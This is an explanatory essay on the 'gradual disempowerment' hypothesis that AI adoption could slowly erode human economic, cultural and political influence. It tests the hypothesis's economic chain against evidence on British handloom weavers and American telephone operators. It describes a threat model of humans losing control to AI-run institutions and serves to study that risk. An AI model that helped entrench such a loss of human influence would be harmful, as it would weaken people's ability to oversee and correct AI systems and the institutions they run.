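# Gradual disempowerment through the economy: AI, human labour and the evidence on automation and inequality

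## The argument that people could lose economic influence gradually, and the terms it needs

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its own affairs without any machine or person seizing it. Firms, governments and households would hand one piece of work after another to AI systems because each handover saves money or time. No single decision would look like giving up control, but people would end up with little say over the economy, culture or the state, and no obvious way to get it back. Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI instead describes a sudden event, in which a system far more capable than people escapes its makers and takes power.

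*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the hypothesis. The six researchers released it in January 2025 and published a version, *Position* (2025), that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format in which researchers defend a view and need not report new results. By the autumn of 2026 the idea had reached general readers. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, one of the six and head of the nonprofit Evitable, said of automation that "we are handing over more and more power to it". A month later, a researcher quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

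The hypothesis covers the economy, culture and states together. Its economic part is the easiest to check against evidence, because economists have long studied what happens when machines take over people's work.

### Why firms make what people want

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's societal systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that markets and governments mostly produce things that people want. In AI safety, alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want from it; here the term applies to institutions. People keep these systems aligned partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have an implicit influence that nobody designed, because firms and governments cannot run without people.

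People have implicit influence over the economy largely because firms need their labour and want their money. A firm that needs workers has to pay them on terms they accept. The workers spend their pay, so other firms earn money by making the food, housing and films that workers want. Even an owner with no interest in anybody's welfare ends up serving people, because they hold most of the money the owner wants. Workers can also refuse to do what they are told, so a company that depends on its accountants will find it harder to falsify the books than a company whose accounts no person sees.

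If the economy no longer needs workers, wages shrink as a share of it, and so does the share of all spending that people fund from their wages. Consumers can still choose what to buy, but they have less money to spend, and a developer choosing between flats and a data centre for the same plot will build for the higher bidder. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. People could lose this influence even if every AI system did exactly what the firm running it asked.

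They also expect AI to make existing faults in markets worse. Some markets already reward firms for harming people, for instance by selling addictive products, and a firm whose AI systems are better at pursuing profit will earn more from that harm.

How much influence people have to lose is disputed. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, objects that Kulveit and colleagues never support their claim that present systems are fairly aligned with people's interests, and that they soften it in a footnote. As counter-evidence it cites a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy questions that came up in the United States between 1981 and 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. The objection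 is fair, but it weakens the economic part of the argument less than the political part, because shops stock what their customers pay for whatever happens in Congress. The argument also requires only that people have some influence that depends on their work. If they start with little, they have less to lose and, as the essay stresses, less ability to notice or resist the loss.

### Four pressures to adopt AI

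Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures to explain why people would let AI replace them even if this is bad for people in general. All four act on individual firms and workers.

The argument starts with competition. A firm that keeps people on a task which AI does more cheaply will lose customers to a rival that does not. A company that insists on human judgement in management will also lose out if AI systems make better or faster decisions. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence, describes the usual economic model, in which a firm compares the cost of doing each task with labour and with capital (machines and software) and chooses the cheaper. Firms in such a model do not consider how their choices affect wages in general, and it is hard to see why real firms would.

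AI systems are also easy to copy. Raising and training one surgeon or engineer takes decades. Once an AI system can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips and electricity allow. The time between the first competent system and the thousandth is therefore likely to be far shorter than it is for people.

Lighter regulation of AI also encourages firms to replace workers. An employer has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax. An AI system brings few of these costs, so a firm can gain by replacing a worker even if the AI does the job no better. This looks like the easiest of the four pressures to remedy, since legislators wrote the rules that create the gap and could tax or regulate AI too.

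Finally, people invest less in human skills when they expect AI to overtake them. Companies cut training, students avoid professions that seem likely to disappear, and investors put money into AI that might have gone into education. These choices help AI pull further ahead of human workers. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Because of it, the other three pressures can take effect before AI is good enough to justify them.

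### Richer and less important, or unable to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs even though the economy is very rich, because businesses that run on AI outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper compares people with so little say in decisions to "cattle in an industrial farm".

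Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to detect, because output per head would rise and the average wage might too. It would not show up in living standards, only in a fall in the share of all income that people earn from work and in their share of all spending. Whether people could keep their economic influence by owning company shares and land is a separate and important dispute.

### Economy, culture and the state

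If people lost only their economic influence, the loss would not have to be permanent, because people routinely use one system to repair another. When an industry mistreats its workers, for example, newspapers can report it, voters can complain and a parliament can change the law. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is so grave because, if it is true, AI would weaken people's influence over all of these systems during the same period, and they could no longer rely on one to repair another.

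The economy, the state and culture all affect one another. Companies that have grown rich on AI can spend money on lobbying and media to influence which laws pass and what the public thinks the problem is. Governments set the rules for those companies. If AI systems also write much of what people read and watch, they help shape what voters and shoppers want. Governments might listen less to citizens whose work they no longer tax, as critics say some oil states do. Asking a government to restrain the AI economy can also do harm, because it gives the state more power while the public is losing influence over government.

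Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe, though they say only that the distortions "may be mutually reinforcing". This feedback between systems would turn a bad century for wages into a permanent loss of influence. It is also the least supported part of the argument, since it depends on three trends moving together.

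### The economic chain in five links

The economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument can be divided into five claims, although they do not present it as numbered steps. Each claim can be examined using history or data.

1. Jobs and wages: AI takes over work that people did, and those people lose their jobs or earn less.
2. Spread between markets: the losses do not stay where they began. Workers who lose one kind of job look for another and push down pay there, and they spend less in local shops. Economists call such effects of one market on another spillovers.
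3. The share going to capital: across the whole economy, a smaller part of income goes to workers and a larger part to owners.
4. Ownership: most people own too little to make up in profits, dividends, interest and rent what they lose in wages.
5. The state: a government that no longer depends on most people's work and taxes has less reason to serve them.

Each claim could fail while the ones before it hold. Workers in one trade can lose their livelihoods, and their town can decline with them, while workers' overall share of national income stays the same. In that case, the argument fails at the claim about spread between markets. Workers could lose a large part of national income and still do well if they owned the machines through pension funds or a public fund. A government might keep serving people who pay no taxes, because they vote. The plentiful evidence that machines have hurt some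 groups of workers therefore supports only the early claims.

### Tasks and the labour share

The terms for testing the chain come from labour economics, especially Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019). *Automation and New Tasks* treats production as a list of tasks, where a task is a unit of work that a firm can give to a person or a machine. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts, transporting the goods and selling them. A job is a bundle of such tasks, so a machine can take over a large part of a job without abolishing it.

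The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest is capital income, which people receive for owning things. Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share at around 60 percent, though economists disagree about how steady it has been. The total that workers receive, the wage bill, follows from one line of arithmetic:

wage bill = output × labour share

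"Output" here means value added, which is what a firm or an economy produces minus the materials it buys. Technology can change either factor in the multiplication, and Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish three effects.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did, and it lowers the labour share. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production raises output and firms need more people for the tasks machines cannot do. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and it raises the labour share. Nineteenth-century mechanisation destroyed much craft work but also created work for machinists, engineers, repairmen, railway conductors and managers. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about half of employment growth between 1980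 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

Their model places all tasks on a line of length one, running from N − 1 to N, ordered from those where machines do best to those where people have the greatest advantage. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, where each task always accounts for the same share of the value of output, the labour share is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers get 60 percent. If machines then take over another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.5 and the labour share falls to 50 percent. If firms then create new work for people, so that N rises to 1.1 and the oldest tasks drop off the other end of the line, the labour share returns to 60 percent. In more general versions, the labour share also depends on wages, the cost of machines and how easily one task can substitute for another, but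 automation still always lowers the labour share in the industry that adopts it, and new tasks for people always raise it.

### From sixty percent to fifty

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Automation then cuts the labour share to 50 percent. Whether workers' total income falls depends on how much automation adds to output.

| Output | Labour share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
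|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (before) | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 110 | 50% | 55 | 55 |
| 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 125 | 50% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Suppose workers receive 60 of an output of 100, and automation then cuts their share to half. If output grows by a tenth to 110, they get 55, which is 5 less than before. They break even at 120, and at 125 they get 62.5 and are better off. The displacement effect is the same in all three cases, and only the productivity effect differs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI in an ageing society, likewise sets the response of wages to AI equal to the productivity effect minus the displacement effect, where the displacement effect is the fall in the labour share.

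This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo reject the common presumption that any technology which raises productivity must also raise the demand for labour. The danger for workers is a machine that is only slightly better than they are, especially where their wages were already low. Such a machine still takes over their work, but it adds little output that could pay for new work elsewhere. A much better machine may do workers less harm because it adds more. The regulatory gap that Kulveit and colleagues describe encourages firms to install machines that are only slightly better.

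At the break-even point, workers earn as much as before, while owners' income has risen by half, from 40 to 60. Workers' share of all income has therefore fallen from three fifths to half. This is relative disempowerment on a small scale, even though nobody is poorer.

The disagreement between optimists and pessimists becomes clearer with larger falls in the labour share. Ordinary growth can make up for a fall from 60 to 50 percent within a decade or so. If the share fell to 5 percent, output would have to reach 1,200, twelve times its old level, before workers got their 60 back. At an output of 2,400 they would receive 120, double what they started with, while 95 percent of income went elsewhere. If the share fell to zero, no amount of growth would restore their labour income. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis concerns a fall towards zero.

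Reinstatement has the opposite effect, and even a small amount can make a large difference. Suppose output is 110 and new tasks raise the labour share from 50 to 55 percent. Workers then receive 60.5, slightly more than before automation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a computer model of an economy after widespread automation, the labour share settles at about 40 percent when no new tasks appear and at about 60 percent when new tasks balance the automated ones. These figures are not forecasts, because the modeller chooses the strength of reinstatement. In another model, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), the labour share does not fall as long as new tasks absorb labour faster than AI displaces it, which is roughly what has happened over long periods in the past.

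The past may be a poor guide, though, and Acemoglu and Restrepo already found stronger displacement and weaker reinstatement in the United States over the three decades before 2019. Reinstatement also requires new tasks that people do better than machines. A power loom could only weave, so people did whatever new work it created. A system that can learn most kinds of mental work might learn the new tasks about as fast as firms invent them. In the model's notation, N and I would then rise together, and the labour share would not recover. Much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment is about whether AI is such a system.

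The wage bill is a total, so it doesn't show how wages are spread among workers. A fall from 60 to 55 could mean the same jobs at about 8 percent less pay, or the same pay for about 8 percent fewer workers. The total can also rise while some workers lose all their wages. Suppose 100 workers share 60 equally, so each gets 0.6. If automation then removes ten of them and the other ninety share 62.5, the table records a gain for labour, with those ninety earning about 16 percent more each and the ten earning nothing.

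### An argument without measurements

Kulveit and colleagues make their case by argument. They do not estimate AI's effect on wages, fit a model to data, or say when any link in the chain should become visible. Their figure for the labour share is background, and they say researchers still have to develop better measures of human influence. This is normal for a position paper and not a failing, but the claim therefore rests on how plausible each step is, and a reader who doubts a step will find no estimate in the paper to dispute.

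The most thorough criticism so far concerns the steps in the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues together with a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both extend present technical and economic trends but say little about the social processes by which people take up, reshape or block a technology. He also objects that they include only feedback loops that increase the danger, with none that counteract it, and that they treat people as onlookers.

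Jedlička argues that people do push back, and history supports him. English workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He cites the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, which in 2023 bargained collectively and went on strike for protective rules on AI. He thinks that the workers whom AI threatens, many of them skilled professionals, may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of machinery. He also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, as the phrase "global and permanent" in Kulveit and colleagues implies, because the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI so differently. He expects the future to branch, with some paths ending in disempowerment and others in backlash, new restrictions or open conflict.

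Some of Jedlička's objections don't apply. The four pressures to adopt AI are mechanisms of the kind he asks for. He says the scenarios ignore self-fulfilling expectations, but anticipatory disinvestment is one such expectation. The riots he cites show that people resist, but they are much weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome, since he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He acknowledges that his account gives no systematic procedure for building scenarios and no way to tell when a given mechanism will determine the outcome. He also allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

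The most convincing part of Jedlička's critique is the complaint about missing brakes, particularly for the later links of the chain. Whether a machine can do a task cheaply is mostly a technical question, but organised people have fought over and changed the rules on who owns machines, who pays tax on them and who may vote many times. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing, and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Their account of implicit influence does suggest a reply. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so a strike by people whom a firm has already replaced costs it nothing. If that is right, the brake that Jedlička describes is strongest early on, while firms still depend on the people who would resist.

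## Handloom weavers and factory wages in Britain, 1780 to 1860

Between about 1770 and 1850, British manufacturers mechanised cotton spinning and then weaving. Weavers prospered because of the spinning machines, but the weaving machines later ruined them. Cotton grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent by 1813, so economic historians have looked for its effects on national wages as well as weavers' wages.

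### Cheap yarn and the golden age of weaving

Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers cross the threads on a loom to make cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that machines cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and to 300 by about 1795. Women who had spun at home lost the work, and many farm labourers' families, now living on the husband's pay alone, ate potatoes and porridge instead of white bread and beef.

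No machine could yet weave the yarn at a profit, so merchants sent it out to weavers, who worked at home on handlooms for a price per piece. The trade was easy to learn, and many former spinners joined it. The economic historian Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806. Between 1793 and 1817, they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's. This is the productivity effect in a neighbouring trade. Cotton workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then largely stopped, probably because the people who lost their work had moved into weaving.

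### The power loom

Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity led to the invention of the power loom, which then ended it. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, spent about £30,000 on a mechanical loom from the 1780s without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with a loom he patented in 1802, although it averaged only about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still compete because factory owners ran it for longer hours and paid the women who tended it less, and because a new machine for preparing the yarn let one woman run two looms. Hand weavers' labour was also very expensive. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only their old wages, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to be profitable, a speed that engineers reached only around 1820. Evidence from the Ulster linen industry supports his argument.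 Wages there were low, and manufacturers kept to handlooms until the famine of the 1840s and emigration made workers scarce.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

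These are Allen's estimates, and the early ones are rough. The best wage series comes from the statistician George Wood, who worked it out in 1910. A handloom weaver earned about 240 pence (one pound in the old currency) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week from 1806 to 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. In 1835 a parliamentary committee worked out what a weaver's weekly earnings could buy. Those earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

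The dates only partly support Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the power loom caused this collapse. Weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth and the number of hand weavers was at its peak. Much of the early fall probably came from crowding, since anyone short of work could take up weaving, and the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 sent soldiers home to look for jobs. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver, and the price of cloth fell as a result.

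Handloom weavers were slow to leave the trade. The historian David Landes attributed this to their obstinate love of independence. Acemoglu and Johnson describe weavers in the good years as more like small businessmen than employees, selling cloth and choosing their own hours. By the 1830s they were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for much less money. But they also had few other jobs to go to. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control.

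### Engels' pause

The weavers were clearly ruined, but it is harder to establish whether British workers as a whole fell behind. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared the growth of output per worker with the growth of real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers just as the period was ending.

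On Allen's figures, workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. The share going to profits rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent, partly at the expense of landowners, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent.

Allen explains this with a model of the whole economy. New technology made each worker as productive as several had been, which is like adding workers. But Britain did not have enough capital, such as mills, machines, houses and towns, for these more productive workers. The effect on wages depends on how easily firms can use capital in place of labour, measured by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of one, the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant however scarce capital is. Below one, the scarcer of the two takes a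 larger share. Allen puts the elasticity in 1810 at about 0.2, so a shortage of capital raised profits a great deal.

The high profits then ended the shortage of capital. Workers saved almost nothing, but in Allen's estimates owners of capital saved about 20 percent of their profits and landowners about 14 percent of their rents. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6 percent of national output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century the stock of capital was growing as fast as the workforce, adjusted for its productivity, and from then on wages rose with output. Population growth made the pause in wage growth worse, because each additional worker needed equipment too. When Allen reran the model without population growth, the pause almost disappeared.

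He fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so it had to match those two years. He did not set the date when wages began to catch up, but the model still gets it about right, which is good evidence for his explanation. This evidence does not rule out other explanations, and in his later paper on the weavers he accepts that displacement by machines, as Acemoglu and Restrepo model it, could also account for the stagnant wages.

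### The price of bread

The size of the pause depends on which wage series one uses. Allen relies largely on Charles Feinstein's series, and the main rival is Gregory Clark's. Acemoglu and Johnson report that real wages rose between 1815 and 1851 by 21 percent in Feinstein's series, 25 percent in Allen's revision of it and 51 percent in Clark's. All three series show little or no growth before 1815. The three economists largely agree on money wages, and the gap comes almost entirely from the prices they use to calculate real wages.

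Bread matters most, because working families spent nearly a third of their budget on bread and flour. Clark estimated the price of bread from the price of wheat, since he suspected that bakers were selling worse loaves. Allen used the recorded price of a standard loaf whose quality was fixed by law. He also objected that Clark, relying partly on a political pamphlet of 1734, had given bread too little weight, and Clark later raised it. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, whose gloomier series better fits their own argument, but recorded prices for a loaf of fixed quality do seem the stronger evidence.

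Clark also thinks that output per person grew by 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, not the 73 percent others estimate. If he is right about both wages and output, workers gained more from industrialisation than owners did. Allen answers that Clark overstated national income in 1801 by using rents on new leases, which rise ahead of other rents during inflation. When Allen refitted his model using Clark's wage estimates alone, the pause was shallower but still there.

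Nicholas Crafts, whose estimates of output Allen uses, raises a more damaging objection. A real wage measures what workers can buy, and they spend most of their money on food and rent. The labour share depends instead on wages relative to the price of what workers produce. If bread becomes dearer while cotton cloth becomes cheaper, a weaver's family can buy less food even though employers pay the same fraction of their income in wages. Crafts finds that wages measured against the price of output grew about as fast as productivity, and that labour's share changed little. He concludes that economists who want a historical case of machines badly hurting labour's share "must look elsewhere".

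Allen had partly anticipated this. Using each year's actual prices, he found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, a modest decline. The weavers' losses appear with any of these price series, as does a long period in which ordinary workers' living standards hardly improved. The claim that income moved from workers to owners is much less secure.

### Ricardo changes his mind

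David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, at first thought that machinery was good for workers. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that it did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to withdraw that opinion.

Ricardo's argument rests on the example of an employer with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 from the goods, he has £5,500 left for the next year's wages, down from £13,000. With the machine, the smaller workforce produces £7,500 of goods, which covers their wages and his £2,000 profit. The employer is no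 worse off, but his wage bill has fallen by more than half. Ricardo concluded that workers who feared machines were not acting from "prejudice and error".

He qualified the claim, writing that inventions usually arrive gradually and that cheaper goods let owners save more, so that in time their savings employ more people. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because the capital would go abroad and the country would lose all the jobs it supported.

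Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief. That same year, troops broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, where many weavers had grievances. This evidence is circumstantial, and in his chapter on machinery he reasons from an invented employer and never mentions power looms. But he had rejected a very similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, so something other than the argument must have persuaded him.

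### New tasks and bargaining power

Allen attributes the recovery to capital accumulation, while Acemoglu and Johnson stress two other changes, one of which is new tasks. The power loom created some work in tending and repairing looms, but far too little to replace what weavers lost, and spinning could not absorb them because it was already mechanised. New kinds of work became common only with the railways from the 1830s, and especially after 1850, when heavy industry and larger factories needed people for design, maintenance and clerical jobs.

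Workers' political and bargaining power also changed. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together, while factory owners quietly agreed not to hire each other's former workers. Under such conditions, a technology can raise the value of labour without raising pay. In the later nineteenth century more men gained the vote and unions won the right to negotiate, and wages rose alongside profits.

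Nobody can separate these causes using one country's history, because capital, railways, unions and the electorate all grew over the same decades. Allen's model reproduces the recovery without votes or unions, which counts against treating them as necessary. But a model of average wages does not cover child labour or the length of the working day, where politics plainly mattered.

### Why the gains came late, and why they came at all

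In the Feinstein and Allen series, real wages began to rise clearly only in the 1830s. A handloom weaver who started at 15 in 1800 would have been at least 45 by then, in a trade that was about to disappear. Cotton factory workers waited even longer, as their real pay rose little between 1820 and about 1850. The recovery mostly benefited different people from those who had suffered before it, and later rises in average wages could not compensate the earlier workers for their losses.

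Economists who lived through the pause also thought it would last. Despite their many disagreements, Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx all expected real wages to stay flat as capitalism developed. Evidence from the sixty years to 1840 supported them, but wages were about to begin the most sustained rise that any country had yet seen.

Wages could rise because factories still relied on people to run the machines. Total employment in cotton, in factories and on handlooms, rose from about 366,000 in 1820 to 455,000 in 1862, even though almost every handloom weaver had gone. Outside a few industries such as cotton, most work had hardly been mechanised. So when owners reinvested their profits in mills and railways, they had to hire more workers to run them, and eventually had to pay them more. Workers who could stop a mill by walking out also had bargaining power.

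Ricardo's reassurance that capital invested at home must create some demand for labour depended on his premise that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". In a letter of June 1821, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". In that case, the saving that ended Engels' pause would have the opposite effect, because all reinvested profit would buy replacements for workers without any need to hire them.

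## Telephone operators in American cities, 1920 to 1940

The American telephone network provides a much cleaner test of how machines affect workers than industrial Britain does. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran most of the network, replaced most local operators with machines, one city at a time, and similar cities often switched at very different dates.

### The switchboard and its operators

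Early telephones had no dial. A caller told an operator at the local exchange whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a board, a task known as call switching. At busy times, an operator who took callers' requests might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour. Telephone companies looked for young women with good hearing, a pleasing voice and patience with irritable customers. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. The work was tiring, but it paid better than factory jobs.

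In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Many more held the job over time, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that about 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

With the new equipment, callers dialled the number themselves. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the call. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

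### Comparing Lawrence with Lowell

Lawrence, a mill town in Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924. Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected such dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census.

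Feigenbaum and Gross measured how women's work changed between censuses in each city that switched, and compared this with the change in cities that had not switched. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes national trends such as the growth of office work, provided that the two groups of cities would otherwise have developed alike. Larger cities switched earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population. In the decades before a switch, young women's employment rates moved similarly in both groups.

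After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young operators there fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent. This removed nearly 2 percent of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the city.

The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. But the share who were young, white, American-born women fell from 68 percent in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940, and their number from roughly 92,000 to 42,000. Companies kept experienced operators for the more complicated calls and hired far fewer beginners, a pattern that economists now look for among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

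### Women already in the job

Historians usually struggle to follow women between censuses because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators over ten years using FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

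In cities that did not switch to dial service, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be telephone operators ten years later. A switch cut that gap by 8 points, or a third. It also made operators about 4 points less likely to be working at all. The drop was largest, at about 7 points, among women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the switchboard. Operators who kept working had moved into occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than those of operators in cities without a switch.

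These averages seem small for the loss of a whole trade, partly because most young operators would have left within ten years anyway. A census every ten years also misses what happened in between. A government report of 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later the telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, other industries had hired 33, and the remaining 27 had neither kind of job. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

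### Young women who came later

Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in the employment rate of women who reached working age after the switch, and no clear change in how many of them were at school or married. The table gives the change in the share of working young women in each occupation, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.9 | −1.2 |
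| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The older group moved mainly into secretarial work, which paid about as well as the switchboard. More of the younger group became waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations they held fell by about 2 percent. Because the shares in the table add up to 100 percent of working women, the share in other jobs had to rise as the operators' share fell. But if the women had spread across other jobs in the usual proportions, restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 percentage points and secretarial work about 0.2.

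It is not certain that employment held up. The estimated change in the share of young women at work is close to zero, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The switch eliminated operator jobs equal to about 0.7 percent of all young women, working or not, so it remains possible that no new jobs made up for the loss. Separate estimates for large cities and for women aged 26 to 35 also show no fall in employment, which makes that possibility less likely.

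### Where the replacement jobs came from

Dial telephones had almost no effect on productivity in the rest of the economy. Telephone companies often raised their rates after a switch, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider machines with so little effect on productivity the most dangerous for workers, yet young women's employment does not seem to have fallen.

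Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the young women the telephone company no longer hired, which would be an example of the reinstatement effect within a single city. Most of the extra secretarial jobs appeared in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who had lost such women to the telephone exchange for years might now hire one as a stenographer to take notes on patients.

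The evidence for this is indirect, because the census recorded people's occupations and industries but not their tasks. Restaurant work, which absorbed more of the young women, did not spread into new industries in the same way. Lower pay could also have persuaded employers to hire more. The census first recorded wages in 1940, and from that one year of data the researchers found no sign that wages fell, but they could not rule out a 10 percent fall. They also found no sign that young white women pushed others, such as Black women, out of these occupations.

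### Why AT&T took so long

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and redirected his calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

AT&T had good reason to automate quickly, because its need for operators grew faster than its network. A network of N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can form more than a billion pairs. As cities grew, more calls had to pass through several operators. An internal memorandum of 1930 warned that the company would soon need most of the young women who met its requirements.

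In their companion study, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to the ties between call switching and the rest of the business. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number, so AT&T had to find other ways to do this work before it could replace them. It also needed new telephones, new directories and often new buildings, as well as technicians to maintain the switches and regulators' approval for new prices, and it had to teach the public to dial. Telephone numbers were another obstacle, because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name followed by four digits. The solution was to print letters on the dial so that callers could spell the start of the exchange's name.

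Feigenbaum and Gross model the problem as a firm with several activities, such as billing and repairs, that all depend on one shared task. Automating a task saves money, and so does using the same kind of technology for the shared task and the activity that depends on it. Suppose one activity costs 80 when people do everything. Automating either the shared task or the activity's own task saves 15, and a mismatch between them adds 20. If the firm automates only the shared task, the cost rises to 85, so it will not do this even if the machine is free. If it automates both, the cost falls to 50, but it must then pay for machines throughout the business, which is worthwhile only if the market is large or the machines are good enough.

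The model also implies that automation can speed up later. Once the shared task is mechanical, automating a remaining activity cuts its cost from 85 to 50, which is more than twice the saving of 15 from the machine alone. The dependence between tasks that blocked the first step then gives the firm a strong reason to finish. AT&T's experience roughly fits this pattern. It experimented for almost two decades, worked out a routine it could repeat in each city, and had 32 percent of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

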